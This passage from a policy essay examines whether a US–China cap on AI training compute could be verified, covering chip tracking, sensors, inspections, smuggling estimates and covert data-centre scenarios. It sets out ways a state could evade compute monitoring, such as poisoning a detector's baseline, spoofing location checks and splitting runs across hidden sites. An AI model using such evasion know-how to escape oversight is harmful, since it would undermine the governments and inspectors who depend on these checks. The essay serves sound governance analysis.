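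3. The company keeps the copies, along with a transcript of every training run: the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
4. Inspectors choose chips at random, check them for tampering and read the hashes.
5. For each hash, the company has to produce a transcript that accounts for it. Inspectors then test the transcript by a method that does not show them the data or the weights.

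The copying has to happen at random moments, because a company that knew the schedule could load innocent weights just beforehand.

Inspectors can have a good chance of catching a banned training run by checking a small share of a company's chips. If the run uses 4 percent of the chips, an inspector who picks n chips at random has a 0.96^n chance of missing every chip in the run, which falls below 10 percent when n reaches 57. Shavit's calculation also allows for chips that happened to save no copy of the model's weights that month. For a company with 100,000 chips, he finds that about 770 inspections a year give a 90 percent chance of catching a run of 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end. For a run of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, 60 inspections a year are enough, because a bigger run leaves evidence on more chips.

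Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors could cover ten million chips worldwide and catch runs of 10^25 FLOP. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses a newer count of 20.2 million chips, from the research group Epoch AI. But the number of inspectors needed rises with the number of chips and falls as the cap on run size is raised, so with twice as many chips and a cap ten times as high, a fifth as many inspectors would be enough.

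The main difficulty with Shavit's scheme is that it needs chips that keep accurate logs even when a government's best engineers are trying to corrupt them. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), on-chip metering and cryptographic proofs of training "do not yet exist at governance grade". Shavit called his paper a high-level design with open problems, and acknowledged that the scheme would miss small training runs, older chips without security features, and copies of already trained models.

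### The methods side by side

Later researchers have added methods that rely less on the chip itself.

| Method | What it can catch | What it misses | Ready now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registries and production records | Chips that disappear between the factory and a declared site | Chips sold before the registry began, or made in a secret factory | Partly |
| Location checks | Chips that someone has moved | What the chips are doing | Nearly, for chips that can prove their identity |
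| Satellite images and power data | Large data centres | Small or well-disguised sites, and what any site is computing | Yes |
| On-site inspection | False inventories and broken seals | Sites nobody has declared, and past computations | Yes, for counting |
| Electrical sensors on chips | Training on chips declared for other work | Disguises designed to beat the sensor | Tested on single chips |
| Network monitoring | Results of undeclared work leaving a site | Work whose results stay inside | Designed, not built |
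| Re-running samples of declared work | False accounts of what chips did | Undeclared work, unless inspectors also add up chip-hours | No |
| Hardware built to report its use | Banned training, on the chip itself | Older chips, and chips that someone has altered | No |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Anything the staff know | Whatever loyal or frightened staff won't tell | Yes |

### Finding the chips

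A chip registry is practical because very few companies can make the parts of an advanced AI chip. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips. Three companies make the fast memory that sits beside them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon. Inspectors could record each chip as it left this supply chain. A registry based on TSMC's books would miss chips from Chinese factories, so inspectors would have to visit those too. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests estimating a factory's maximum output from its floor area and number of lithography machines.

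Existing chips are harder to trace. From public information, Epoch AI has identified the corporate owners of 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips, but the data centres it has identified house only 15 percent of the total. Governments could learn more by requiring owners to declare their chips, though a government planning to cheat would leave some out.

To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that completes the round trip within ten milliseconds can be no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A chip moved from Singapore to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. Because the owner can delay a reply but not speed it up, a quick reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow one proves little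 about where it is.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes how manufacturers such as Nvidia could add a location check to advanced chips with a firmware update, and mentions that legislators are considering it as a way to stop smuggling. A determined government might extract the secret key that a chip uses to prove its identity, have a machine in Singapore answer with that key, and use the chip somewhere else. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes stronger physical protection for the key. It also describes a device that could work out its own position and report only that it was in a permitted area. Militaries would find that kind of check easier to accept.

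Satellites can photograph data centres without anyone's permission. Data centres are recognisable in the images mainly by their cooling equipment, which is unusually large for the size of the building. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, software for recognising data centres found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Ten megawatts is enough to power about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model from 2022. One-megawatt sites use the same kind of cooling as hospitals and supermarkets.

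The result comes from a single study of sites that nobody was trying to hide. Intelligence agencies may do better against ordinary sites and worse against disguised ones. Wasil and colleagues list several ways to hide a data centre, such as building it underground, releasing its heat into a large body of water, or putting it inside a power station. Electricity records would only partly help inspectors, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power day and night. In China, inspectors would also need state-owned power companies to provide the records.

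### Watching known data centres

Arms control inspectors have plenty of experience checking declared sites. The New START treaty allowed the United States and Russia 18 inspections each a year, and the IAEA puts numbered seals on nuclear material so that inspectors can tell whether anyone has moved it. Inspectors could count AI chips, check serial numbers and seal cabinets in much the same way. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can also demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious site at short notice.

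Inspectors could also switch off a known data centre and keep checking that it stayed off, which Koopmanschap and Barten treat as the reliable last resort. But neither country would accept that for the thousands of chips that run AI models for its businesses. An inspector can't tell by looking at a running rack of chips whether it is serving customers or training a model, so checking a cap requires instruments that can distinguish the two.

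The best evidence that electrical sensors can work comes from *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026). Kimpson clamped a current probe around a cable supplying one Nvidia H200 chip and fitted a detector only to recordings of the chip idling and answering requests. The detector raised an alarm at anything that looked different, so Kimpson did not have to guess in advance how a cheat would disguise training. In a test with 188 bursts of training hidden among ordinary work, each lasting from five seconds to four minutes, the detector caught all of them, half within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

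Kimpson's experiment used a single chip and a very small language model, and he did not test an operator who adjusted the disguise after studying the detector. He cites two earlier studies that did fit detection software to examples of AI training. Both reached 97 or 98 percent accuracy in ordinary tests, but in one the detection rate fell to 43 percent against a disguise the software had not been trained on.

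One false alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if it were typical, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms, since a frontier training run would trigger alarms on thousands of chips at once.

Kimpson also found a way to defeat his own detector. An operator could secretly run some training while inspectors record what permitted work looks like. The detector sets its alarm threshold so that it would flag 5 percent of that recording, so if 5 percent of the recording is training, the threshold rises to the level of training. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of permitted work, the detector missed every run of one disguised type. It still caught undisguised training and raised no false alarms, so a simple test would have suggested that it worked. Inspectors could make the recording on their own chips instead,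 but a recording from one chip might not fit another.

**Network monitoring.** *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a device on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The device would hash all the traffic and send only the hashes to inspectors, while the company kept the traffic itself. Inspectors could later pick hashes at random and ask the company to prove, in a secure facility, that the matching data came from the work it had declared. If the company had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one misreported record.

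A company might try to smuggle out a model by hiding it in the timing of its messages or in unused parts of their headers. The device would therefore rewrite the headers and even out the timing. Passive optical splitters would let the company see everything sent to the inspectors, so neither side would have to rely on a processor the other had built.

Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. Their design would catch the results of secret training being sent out of the building, but not the training itself. Guards would still have to stop people from carrying drives out, and the device would not catch a government that used the secret model only inside the building.

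An inspector can check a company's account of what its chips did by repeating small random parts of the work and comparing the results. Combined with a count of chip-days, this can also expose undeclared work. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. Over 30 days it has 3 million chip-days available, and inspectors confirm that declared work used 2.9 million. The missing 100,000 chip-days could have produced at most about 8.6 × 10^24 operations, far below a cap of 10^26. But the same gap every month would add up to more than the cap within a year, so inspectors would have to keep a running total or demand an explanation for small gaps.

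The main requirement for checking compliance by repeating a company's computations is a data centre that both governments trust not to leak the company's data and models. No such data centre exists, and Scher and Thiergart call the requirement "a tall order" in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Repeating a computation on AI chips also doesn't always give exactly the same answer, so inspectors have to tolerate small differences, and a cheat can try to hide something in them.

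Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, think that security features inside chips could eventually be the most accurate way to check how the chips are used. But they also say these features have the most severe security problems of any method, partly because governments may not trust the suppliers.

Nvidia tried something similar in 2021, when it sold graphics cards with firmware that detected cryptocurrency mining and slowed it down. By the following year miners could bypass the limit completely, although they had much less money and expertise than a government would.

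Beijing would also worry about what other information an American chip might report. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected back doors in one of its chips, while American legislators were proposing location checks. Sensors and network devices that both governments can take apart avoid much of this problem, and engineers can add them to chips already in use.

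### Asking the staff

A frontier training run involves many people, any of whom might report a violation. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews the simplest methods and the closest to ready, although their value depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal those people are. American financial regulators pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their information. Wasil and colleagues cite Merrill Lynch, which paid $415 million in 2016 after three people, who received $83 million, revealed that it had misused customers' money.

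A reward is unlikely to persuade Chinese engineers to report violations if they expect to go to prison for it. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular interviews in person. If inspectors met every engineer privately a few times a year, nobody would have to attract suspicion by asking for a meeting. Engineers might still fear for their families. In 2002 the UN Security Council gave weapons inspectors in Iraq the right to interview people abroad and bring their relatives out too, but China seems very unlikely to agree to that.

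### How long would it take to build?

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* compares a secret training run under inspection to getting a plane off a runway without an air-traffic controller noticing. Inspections, interviews and company records would make secret training much harder at a site that inspectors visited. The comparison works less well for a site they had never heard of, and a government could show them falsified logs.

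In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judge that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computation today, but could after five years of serious effort. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, including that companies can spread training over many small sites and that intelligence agencies will use the same kinds of chips for secret work. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, likewise believe that a determined state could get around technical verification methods until researchers make substantial progress.

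The hawks are mostly right about the present but probably wrong to call verification impossible. McGuire said that an agreement made today could not be verified, and Harack and colleagues reach much the same conclusion about a cap that leaves ordinary AI services running. But they also list the engineering tasks that remain, and several of these look cheap compared with a single frontier training run. Washington could fund them without negotiating with anyone. If it waits until an agreement looks attractive, it may have to sign before the tools to verify it exist.

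### Secrets

Even good instruments may reveal too much. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman used this problem in 2020 to explain why arms control is so rare. To prove that it is complying, a government has to let its rival look at its forces, and what the rival learns may help it win a war. An agreement is possible only if some level of access is enough to expose cheating but not enough to endanger the side being inspected. If no such level exists, the two governments will not sign, even if both want the limit and intend to keep it.

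Under New START, American and Russian inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid their design. The treaty depended on that number, which revealed little of military use.

AI makes this harder because the same data centre may serve a bank, train a commercial model and analyse intelligence. In 2023 Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argued that technologies with both civilian and military uses are hardest to limit through arms control when those uses are hard to tell apart and the technology is spread throughout the economy. They placed AI in this "dead zone" for arms control in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. Nuclear weapons programmes have distinctive facilities that inspectors can visit without touring the rest of the economy, whereas separating military AI from civilian AI would require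 inspecting both.

A cap on compute avoids part of this problem, since inspectors don't have to decide whether a model is military. But they still have to work in buildings full of military and commercial secrets. An inspector who stole a leading model's weights would have the result of the whole training run, whereas a nuclear inspector who learned how many warheads a missile carried would have only information about the weapon.

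The United States would probably lose more secrets through inspections than China would, because its companies have more to steal. If China declared where all its data centres were, it would be giving potential attackers a list of targets.

Hashes, sealed sensors and jointly guarded data centres are meant to show a rival that a number is below a limit without revealing anything else. *AI Verification* (Harack 2026) presents such tools as a way for states and companies to avoid exposing their secrets. If they worked as designed, they could move AI out of the dead zone. For now, the two governments would have to choose between inspections that reveal too much and ones that find too little.

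### Finding out in time

Verification also has to be quick. Wasil and colleagues want cheating detected before it gives the cheater any meaningful advantage.

Suppose a covert project takes two years, and each year the other side has a 50 percent chance of discovering it. The chance that it stays hidden for both years is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 percent. This table shows the chance of staying hidden for other figures.

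| Chance of discovery each year | One-year project | Two-year project | Three-year project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 49% | 34% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 13% |
| 80% | 20% | 4% | 1% |

Doubling the length of a secret AI project helps inspectors as much as repeating all their work, which partly explains why advocates of an agreement care about the supply of chips. A government that can hide only a few chips would need longer to train anything dangerous, though better algorithms would shorten that time.

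Discovering the two-year project near its end may also be too late. If Washington needed six months to confirm the evidence, persuade its allies and restart its own training, it would have to discover the project within 18 months. With a 50 percent chance of discovery each year, the chance of that is 1 − 0.5^1.5, or about 65 percent, so the project has about a 35 percent chance of succeeding.

The simple calculation also assumes that every project is equally easy to find. Suppose half of all covert projects are careless, with an 80 percent chance of discovery each year, and the other half are careful, with a 20 percent chance. The average chance of discovery in the first year is still 50 percent. But the projects that remain after that year are mostly careful ones, so 34 percent of all projects go undiscovered for two years, rather than 25 percent. If years go by without a discovery, inspectors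 should therefore become more confident that nobody is cheating, but less confident that they would catch anyone who was.

How reliably inspectors must detect cheating depends on the size of the American lead. McGuire's estimate implies that a secret Chinese project could catch up within eight months of a halt. If inspectors had a 50 percent chance of discovering the project each year, it would have a 63 percent chance of catching up unnoticed. To have a 90 percent chance of discovering it in time, they would need a yearly chance of about 97 percent. A longer lead would give them more time, so following McGuire's advice to widen it would also make an agreement easier to verify.

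A government can also break the agreement openly, by expelling the inspectors and using the chips it has already declared. A site with 100,000 chips, each running at 40 percent of a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, would finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. The other side would know on the first day but have only a month to respond.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran addressed this problem by removing centrifuges and enriched uranium, which lengthened the time Iran would have needed to make enough material for a bomb from two or three months to about a year. An AI agreement could similarly limit how many chips a country kept at one site, or how fast data could travel between groups of them, so that a large training run took longer to start. Washington would have less to fear from an open breakout than from a secret one, because American companies have far more computing power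 and could resume training immediately.

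## Could China hide enough computing power to break a limit?

A government that wanted to break a cap in secret would need chips that inspectors had not counted, a building to put them in and enough electricity to run them. How hard these are to hide depends mainly on how high the cap is.

### The size of a secret run

Nvidia's H100 chip can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second. If a training run gets 40 percent of that from each chip, one chip performs this many operations in 180 days:

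10^15 × 0.4 × 180 × 86,400 ≈ 6.2 × 10^21.

A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 16,000 H100 chips. Nvidia rates each chip at 700 watts, and an AI data centre draws roughly twice as much power as its chips alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. The run would therefore draw about 22 megawatts.

| Size of run | H100s needed for 180 days | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 160 | 0.2 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP | 16,000 | 22 MW |
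| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 80,000 | 110 MW |
| 10^27 FLOP | 160,000 | 225 MW |

Proposed caps cover this whole range. Koopmanschap and Barten compared four proposals that name a figure. The strictest comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, and would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Two others would ban only runs above 10^27 FLOP. Nobody could enforce the strictest cap by looking for data centers, since 160 chips fit into two shipping containers with ordinary air conditioning.

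A real project would probably need more compute than the table suggests, because developers usually use more for experiments than for the final run. But a cheating developer could do some of those experiments openly, in runs below the cap.

A data centre that could do a training run of 10^26 FLOP would be small by current standards. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s and draws 170 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). It could finish such a run in about five weeks. Yet Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts it at only 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

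Ordinary industrial sites can draw far more than 22 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 American cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 each. A large aluminium smelter can draw several hundred megawatts. A government could also generate power off the grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers generate up to the low hundreds of megawatts.

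Huawei's chips would make a secret site somewhat larger. Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100's worth of computing, so the same run would take about 34 megawatts at that rate.

### How many chips does China have?

Analysts count chips in H100-equivalents, which weight each chip by its speed relative to an H100. Figures in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) imply that China had acquired about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories by the end of 2025. Epoch estimates that smugglers brought in another 660,000, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It expects Huawei to make 880,000 in 2026.

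Together these come to about 2.7 million by the end of 2026, or between 2.4 and 3.7 million given the uncertainty about smuggling alone. The total leaves out chips imported or smuggled this year, the output of other Chinese chipmakers, and chips that have worn out.

Epoch estimates Huawei's 2026 output at just under 4 percent of Nvidia's. McGuire's figure is 2 percent, but it compares China with all American firms. Adding Google's chips to Nvidia's would lower Epoch's figure.

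The percentages hawks cite to show how far behind China is should not reassure an inspector. Huawei's 2026 output could supply about 55 secret training runs of 10^26 FLOP at once. One such run would take about 0.6 percent of China's chips, and a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take about 3 percent. To rule out the smaller run, a registry would have to cover more than 99 percent of China's chips.

Chinese inspectors would have an even harder job in the United States. Epoch estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute sold or made since 2022 has ended up there, so 16,000 chips would be about 0.1 percent of the American stock. American whistleblowers and journalists would make up for some of this difficulty.

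### Where chips could escape the count

China's own factories are the most worrying gap, because foreign suppliers have no record of their output. Epoch estimates Huawei's production largely from the number of memory chips the company can obtain. It expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips this year, about a third of them using foreign memory that the company stockpiled or smuggled. If Huawei has more of that memory than Epoch thinks, it can make more chips than that.

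Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible for now because such plants are too large and complex. Cheating would more likely involve under-reporting the output of a known factory. Every chip factory scraps some defective chips, and a manager could record working ones as scrap. Diverting 2 percent of Huawei's annual output this way would provide enough chips for a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

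Chinese chips may also be good enough to train large models. Meituan, a food-delivery company, says it trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 Chinese-made AI chips, though Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that claim is plausible.

Smuggled chips are harder to count, and Epoch estimated their number in two ways. It added up the schemes alleged in indictments and press reports, which involve about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and assumed that investigators notice roughly a quarter of all smuggling. It also multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each probably sells. The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000. That agreement is mildly reassuring, but Epoch based its detection rate partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allows for a rate anywhere from 10 to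 80 percent.

Other evidence suggests large-scale smuggling. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's work on the grey market draws on that study, so the two are not independent. Trade records provide separate evidence. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Epoch AI found that Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports.

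Two alleged schemes, involving the server maker Super Micro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for almost 90% of the total in Epoch's list. Each alone would have diverted more than the 80,000 chips needed for a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Prosecutors have not yet proved most of the allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China.

Many small lots of smuggled chips pass through perhaps a hundred sellers, some of whom handle a few dozen chips a month. Selling smuggled chips is legal inside China, so Beijing may not know who has each one. Even if it meant to comply, it could declare 16,000 chips too few, and an inspector could not easily tell an honest mistake from a secret programme.

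Licensed imports are much easier to trace, since the seller knows the buyer and the serial numbers, but they could add a great many chips to China's total. The Trump administration approved limited exports of the H200 in January 2026. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make until at least 2028 or 2029. They would also roughly double its stock, so a secret run of 10^26 FLOP would need only 0.3 percent of the enlarged stock. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few H200s so far.

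Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips in Japan. Each B200 has about as much computing power as two and a half H100s, so this contract alone provides more than twice what a run of 10^26 FLOP requires.

Nobody has published a total for the US computing power China rents through the cloud, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, and cloud companies don't report one to the US government. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the government would have to make them identify their customers. The Commerce Department's November rules target these rentals. This might be the easiest gap to close under a treaty, because the countries hosting the chips could check the data centres themselves.

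Chips that companies bought before any agreement are another possible source of hidden computing power. Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million chips worldwide would remain unaccounted for even after a serious effort to trace their owners. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

Some advocates of an agreement assume much better tracking. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a joint US–Chinese regime called Plan A, which relies on tracking 98.5 percent of chips (*AI Futures Project Releases Plan A*, 2026). If authorities missed 1.5 percent of China's chips, about 41,000 would be untracked. A programme that controlled all of them could complete a run of 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 180 days. Many would probably be broken or scattered, so tracking 98.5 percent would make a secret run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP very hard but would not rule out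 one of 10^26.

### Could anyone find the building?

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if China deliberately concealed computing sites, nobody could rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the upper end would be difficult to hide. Sites of those sizes could complete training runs of about 6 × 10^25 to 6 × 10^26 FLOP in 180 days.

A data centre with 10,000 H100s fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres, where the cooling towers that analysts look for would stand out. In the United States, 3 percent of commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. A careful cheat would therefore put the chips inside a large factory that already had cooling towers.

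Satellite images are much more useful when analysts know where to look. At Huawei's Horinger site, Epoch AI used moving cooling-tower fans, water vapour and parked cars to date the opening of individual buildings. The first was running 20 months after workers began clearing the land. But Huawei did not hide the site, and Epoch also used company disclosures and a local government announcement. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat their own figures for Chinese AI clusters as a lower bound because China's data are so opaque.

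Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how large a site could stay hidden, but not for how long. Secret nuclear sites offer a rough comparison.

| Site | Work began | Outsiders learned of it | Time hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's electromagnetic uranium enrichment | Early 1980s | 1991, after the Gulf War | About nine years |
| Syria's reactor near al-Kibar | About 2001 | 2007 | About six years |
| Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz | About 2000 | 2002, when an exile group announced it | About two years |
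| Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow | 2006 or 2007 | By 2009, when Western leaders announced it | Three years or less |

American officials said they had known about Fordow for several years before the announcement, so intelligence agencies may find sites well before the public hears of them. But the table includes only sites that somebody found. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) cites the Syrian reactor that Israel bombed as an example of intelligence agencies finding an undeclared site. It suggests that they could look for secret data centres among new buildings with no obvious purpose and factories that could be converted.

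A secret AI project could finish in less time than it took to discover most of these sites. Huawei's new buildings take about two years from the start of construction to full operation, and converting a factory might take less. With six months for training, the whole project might take one and a half to two and a half years. Nuclear sites also leave evidence behind. Inspectors found uranium particles at the Syrian site after its destruction, but someone can carry a finished AI model out of a building on a portable drive.

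*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) uses a more hopeful 90 percent chance of detection, based on the standard that international inspectors set for significant diversions of nuclear material. But that standard applies mainly to material that inspectors are already counting. The study assumes it also holds for undeclared enrichment, but the Iraqi and Syrian cases fit that assumption poorly.

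Hidden AI sites are easier to look for than hidden nuclear sites in one respect, because frontier chips come from very few factories and analysts can try to trace where the chips went. A covert enrichment plant, by contrast, can use uranium mined at home, and several countries have learned to build centrifuges.

### Splitting the run

Three 7.5-megawatt sites could together handle a run of 10^26 FLOP. Each would fall below the 10 megawatts at which satellite detection failed in the test that Koopmanschap and Barten describe. Ten sites of about 2 megawatts would be even harder to spot.

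The sites would have to exchange large amounts of data while training, which slows the work. China has been building fast links between data centres. *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, by the data-centre installer Introl, describes a network that began operating in December 2025 and joins sites in 40 cities. Chinese media claim it achieves 98 percent of the efficiency of a single data centre. That claim is about pooled computing in general and does not show that anyone has trained a frontier model this way.

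Splitting a training run across many sites also gives investigators more places to find. Suppose one large site has a 50 percent chance of being discovered in a year. If ten small sites each had a 7 percent chance, independent of the others, the chance that at least one would be discovered is about 52 percent (1 − 0.93^10). Splitting the run therefore lowers the cheat's risk only if each site's chance is below about 7 percent. With 1,000 sites, each would need a chance below 0.07 percent. Finding one site could also lead investigators to the others through its suppliers or network traffic.

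In an extreme version of this plan, a cheat might train a model on thousands of small clusters linked by the internet. Each would be too small to need registering under MIRI's proposed agreement, which covers clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s. If inspectors found one, its owner could deny any wrongdoing. MIRI simulated such runs in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) and recommended also limiting each unregistered cluster to 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory. It estimated that this would nearly double the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and require five times as many clusters.

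To stay below the registration limit, China would need to spread the hidden computing power across tens of thousands of sites, and technicians would have to visit each one to install and maintain it. MIRI reasonably thinks somebody would reveal the scheme. But a government already breaking the agreement could ignore the registration limit too. Ten unregistered sites on land the state controls would need far fewer people, though China would have no innocent explanation if inspectors found them.

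### Military bases

The US and Chinese militaries would probably want their own AI chips left out of the count, especially if McGuire is right that neither government would give up much military use of AI.

A military exemption could undo a cap even if it limited the number of chips it covered. With 20,000 exempt H100s, a military could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 145 days. An exemption for whole bases would be worse, because outsiders would not know how many chips were inside. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that methods for spotting underground construction may not distinguish a data centre from other buried military facilities.

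*Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* speculates that a military complex in the southwest of the capital, where the Financial Times reported signs of underground construction, could hide an AI data centre. The site covers about 1,500 acres, and a building for 16,000 chips would take up less than a thousandth of it. This shows only that a data centre would fit there, as it would on any large base.

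The same problem would arise in the United States, since the National Security Agency would not want Chinese inspectors in its data centers. If the two governments could not agree on some limited form of access, each would have to rely on its spies.

### Spies

The New York Times reported in 2017 that China had killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 CIA sources between 2010 and 2012, the loss that Durns described in the Washington Examiner. The agency has been trying to recruit replacements, and in 2025 it published videos in Mandarin aimed at Chinese officials. Outsiders can't tell how well this has worked.

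The loss matters more for AI than for missiles, because satellites can count missile silos but cannot show what a computer in a converted factory is doing. A site with 16,000 chips might also employ only a few dozen people, most of whom would not need to know what it was for.

Some signs of a secret project can be seen without an agent inside it. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. Analysts could similarly watch for leading Chinese AI researchers who stop publishing or disappear from their companies. But many companies already keep their best methods secret, so a halt in publishing would be weaker evidence than it was in 1942.

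### Can hawks rely on tracking chips?

Hawks who oppose a treaty often want stricter export controls, and enforcing either one depends on knowing where chips are. Dodge and Hochberg cite smuggling as a reason to doubt that anyone could enforce AI arms control, but they would extend export controls even to "the chips already in the wild".

McGuire's position has a similar tension. He calls any agreement impossible to verify, but says the loopholes in export controls are "a policy choice that can be changed". If Washington could close them, better tracking must be possible, and a treaty could use it too.

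The two positions are still compatible, because export controls can tolerate many more leaks than a treaty can. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips provide about 3 percent of the world's AI compute. In *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, it judged that smuggling was unlikely to bring in the millions of chips China would need to significantly close the gap with the largest American cloud companies. So export controls can keep China well behind even if 660,000 chips get through, while a cap of 10^26 FLOP could fail if 16,000 did, about one-fortieth as many.

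A hawk can therefore reasonably trust chip tracking enough to support export controls but not enough to support a low cap. This claim is narrower than Dodge and Hochberg's because it leaves open whether tracking could support a higher cap, which a cheat would have to hide 80,000 or 160,000 chips to break.

Export controls reduce the number of chips in China, so a secret run of a given size takes up a larger share of the stock and should be harder to hide. This supports McGuire's plan to tighten controls before negotiating. It also weakens the case for loosening controls in exchange for a safety pact, which Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations told The Wire China that Washington should consider, as Domino Theory reported. Loosening them would give inspectors more chips to track just as their work began.

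But export controls also push Chinese companies towards Huawei and smugglers, whose chips are the hardest for foreigners to count. After Washington restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, smugglers moved more than $1 billion of Nvidia chips into China in about three months, according to Financial Times reporting that Epoch cites. Unlike the H20s that China had bought legally, the smuggled chips came without sales records that inspectors could use.

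## Do gains in efficiency defeat a limit on computing power?

Even if inspectors could find every chip in China, training methods would keep improving. The same chips, running for the same number of days, produce a more capable model each year because engineers improve the model's design, choose better training data and waste less computation. Epoch AI tracks these gains, often called algorithmic progress, in *AI software progress*. If these gains come fast enough, a cap on training compute will soon allow models that the two governments meant to prevent.

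### How fast do methods improve?

Algorithmic efficiency is usually measured by how much training compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If last year's model took 10^26 FLOP and this year's does equally well with a third of that, efficiency has tripled. Published estimates of the yearly gain range from about threefold to about sixtyfold.

The lowest estimate of efficiency gains comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). It is based on more than 200 results from models of 2012 to 2023, all scored on how well they predicted the words in a few standard collections of text. The compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain a year. The 95 percent confidence interval is 5 to 14 months, or a yearly gain of 1.8 to 5.3 times. The estimate covers only pre-training, the first and usually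 largest stage of training, and leaves out the later stages, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or to reason.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale of capability. They assumed that

capability = k × log(training FLOP) + b,

where k is how much capability extra compute buys and b is the quality of the methods and data. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that a company had trained in the same way. They could then work out b for every other model and see how fast it rose. With k at 0.168 and b rising by 0.297 a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six times, each year. But k comes from only twelve models, in three generations of Meta's Llama. One generation alone would give a yearly gain of 4 and another a gain of 20, and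 the full range runs from 1 to 50.

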